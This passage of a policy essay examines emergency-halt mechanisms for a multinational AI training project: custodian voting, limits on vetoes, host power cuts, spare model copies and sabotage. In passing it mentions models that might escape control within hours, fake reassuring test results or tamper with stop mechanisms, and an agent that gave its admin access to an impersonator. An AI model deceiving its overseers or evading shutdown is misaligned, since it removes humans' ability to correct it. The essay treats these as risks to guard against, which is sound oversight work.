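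All this depends on the custodians making their mistakes independently. The example is related to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters' judgments can fail to be independent even if the voters never speak to one another. Jurors who hear the same lying witness will tend to make the same mistake, and so would custodians who read the same instruments.

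This example keeps each custodian's error rates the same but changes what causes the errors. Half of each custodian's false alarms now come from a faulty instrument that all nine rely on, and 30% of real emergencies leave no trace in the custodians' shared data.

| Custodians needed | False halts, independent | False halts, shared data | Emergencies caught, independent | Emergencies caught, shared data |
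|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% of days | 4.9% of days | 99.97% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.34% of days | 0.59% of days | 99.6% | 70% |
| 5 | 1 day in 80 million | 0.50% of days | 73% | 70% |

With shared data, no trigger catches more than 70% of emergencies, and going from two custodians to five hardly reduces false halts. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can reverse the advantage of majority voting, so anyone who bases a safety claim on such a vote needs to measure the correlation. Checking how often pairs of custodians agree would not be enough, because groups with the same correlations between pairs can differ greatly in accuracy (*Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, 2026).

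The founders would gain more from having each custodian monitor training in a different way than from raising the voting threshold. One custodian could measure the data centres' power use, another could measure their network traffic, and a third could run its own tests on saved copies of the model. A faulty sensor or a model that cheated on one test would then be less likely to mislead all of them.

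They should also expect to disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how often an independent panel splits with at least two members on each side. For nine independent custodians who each recognise an emergency with probability 0.6, this would happen in 93% of real emergencies. A founder that wanted training to continue could therefore nearly always point to a division among them. Agreement could also mislead the custodians, since Sasahara and colleagues find that advisers with correlated errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent ones.

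### Turning a veto into a delay

Suppose one custodian can order a 72-hour halt, which lapses unless the founders vote to confirm it. If they don't, that custodian can't order another for 87 days. Acting alone, it can stop work for at most three days in every 90, or 3.3% of the time. Each halt would waste roughly $240 million of hardware time in Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run. Even so, a custodian that can only delay the run briefly has much less bargaining power than one that can stop it indefinitely.

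Nine custodians acting in turn could stop work for 27 days in 90, or 30% of the time. But if each founder had one vote, any five who wanted a halt could confirm one without taking turns. Abuse by a minority is more realistic. Four founders who kept losing the confirmation vote could still stop work 13% of the time by taking turns.

Honest mistakes could do as much damage. At the false alarm rate in the example, each custodian would halt the run by mistake about 100 days after its last ban ended. Together the nine would keep the run stopped roughly 14% of the time, and at any moment nearly half of them would be banned and unable to respond to a real emergency.

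A shorter initial halt would help. One custodian could stop the run for an hour, at most once a week, and a second would have to agree to extend the halt to 72 hours. In the example, mistaken one-hour stops would then take up about 0.4% of the time and mistaken 72-hour halts about 1%. A custodian acting alone in bad faith could stop work for only one hour a week.

The ban on repeat halts must apply to the custodian, whatever reason it gives for the next halt. Perez describes how US officials got around a similar limit in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling, so the Interior Department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the first ruling covered only the original drilling ban.

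Control over the confirmation vote matters just as much. The US could end every halt after 72 hours if votes were weighted by investment, and any founder could do so if confirmation had to be unanimous. Giving each founder one vote and requiring a simple majority of those voting would avoid both vetoes. The US might refuse to have only one vote out of nine, but the treaty could reassure it by making long halts harder to sustain. For example, five founders could confirm a halt for 30 days, and any extension would need six.

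For a longer halt, the founders should also say what must change before training resumes. The US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date and lasted 20 months, until the regulator had specified the repairs each aircraft needed. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI systems expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that the operator had met them.

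One argument for keeping the veto comes from Aarne and Petrie, who suggest that major powers could reasonably demand one over frontier AI research, since everyone would bear the consequences if it went wrong. This is a good argument about whether anyone should start such a project, but it is weaker for governments that have already joined one, because any of them could use the veto to demand a larger share of the profits.

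### The host's control of the power supply

A treaty can't physically prevent a host government from cutting the power to a data centre on its own soil. Every host therefore has some power to stop the run for as long as it likes, whatever limits the founders put on formal halts.

Spare sites would also limit this power to delaying the run. To continue at full speed without any one country's chips, the founders would need 12.5% more chips than the run required if nine countries hosted equal shares. If the US hosted half, they would need twice as many. That would raise the cost of the server racks in Epoch AI's hypothetical run from $150 billion to $300 billion.

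The American half would then be large enough to train the model at full speed by itself, so protecting the run against an American power cut would make an American seizure easier. Equal shares would avoid this but would be harder to negotiate. Forethought puts half the computing in the US because this would make the project more attractive to the American government, and because electricity there is generally cheaper and its supply easier to expand.

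Spare copies of the AI model add to the risk, because a host that already has the chips would need only the weights to continue alone. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs deciding whether to keep an AI agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A bloc does better on average by breaking the agreement if *W*(1 − *d*)*p* is greater than 1, where *W* is the value of winning, *d* is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the bloc's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, *p* must be above about 74%. A host with a full copy of the AI model and enough chips to train it would be much closer to that figure than a host with neither.

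The founders could reduce the temptation by keeping the spare copies encrypted and decrypting one only after a host had dropped out. This would take longer than switching to a copy already running, but a slow restart is tolerable. Under Forethought's rule, however, six of the nine founders would have to supply their key shares to decrypt a copy, so a host that had cut the power would need only three allies to keep the run stopped.

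If a lost connection halts the run, the founders could also use the spare sites to restart it after 72 hours without the disconnected data centre. This would prevent its host from keeping the project idle by damaging its own cable.

Spare sites don't help against a host that has a complete copy of the model and refuses to stop. The halt order would at least expose the refusal within minutes, while the other hosts still had time to secure their own copies and pressure the one that refused.

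### Sabotage, fear and other objections

Anyone who can stop a training run can also sabotage it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers letting worried staff only request a pause, which a review team would quickly assess. It finds it safer to let staff pause the run immediately, because nobody can rule out an AI system slipping out of control within hours. To limit sabotage, it requires senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Toyota takes a similar risk by letting any worker on a production line pull a cord to stop the line. In a shared project, officers should record who ordered each halt and why, so that other governments would notice if one government's halts kept coinciding with its trade disputes.

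False evidence is harder to guard against. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown. In another case, an AI agent shut itself down and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Custodians would therefore need cryptographic signatures on stop orders and a stop mechanism that the model could neither read nor alter. Because a capable model might also fake reassuring results, custodians should demand stronger evidence to restart a run than to pause it.

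An abrupt stop can itself do harm. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and left its locomotive shut down. Without the engine running to maintain pressure, the air brakes gradually failed. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people.

Stopping a training run suddenly is less risky than stopping AI agents, which may have work in progress elsewhere. Instructions the agents have already sent can take effect after they stop, and a sudden power cut may destroy the logs that would show what they did. Where time allows, operators should first cut the agents' access to outside systems, then save the logs and the model, and then turn off the chips.

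Chips could keep running during some halts. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a pause in which companies could use their computing power only to run models for outside customers. The companies would keep earning money from their chips, which would make a false halt cheaper. But developers might generate data beforehand to use in training after the pause.

Officials may be too afraid to act, or may assume somebody else will. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling passengers to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents don't prove the campaign worked. Trained professionals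 also hesitate. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it every time.

Regular drills would make stopping feel less exceptional. In some of them, operators should actually stop the chips, which would reveal any site that responded slowly or failed to stop. The treaty could also protect officers from punishment for honest mistakes and require them to record their reasons when they decide not to halt.

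Some governments will object that an unelected officer has no right to stop a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. One answer is to review each halt after the officer orders it. The AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the US would give companies 48 hours to ask officials to reconsider an order, and officials five days to answer, while the order stays in force. On that timetable, a 72-hour halt would usually end before anyone had ruled on it, so the founders would need a faster review or have to accept that the review could only hold the officer to account later.

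The founders should be especially careful about giving officers wide discretion. AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could more easily abuse rules based on judgements of risk than limits on computing, which apply equally to every company. The founders could begin by giving officers only the one-hour pause, then extend it to 72 hours after reviewing the logs to see how well officers had used it.
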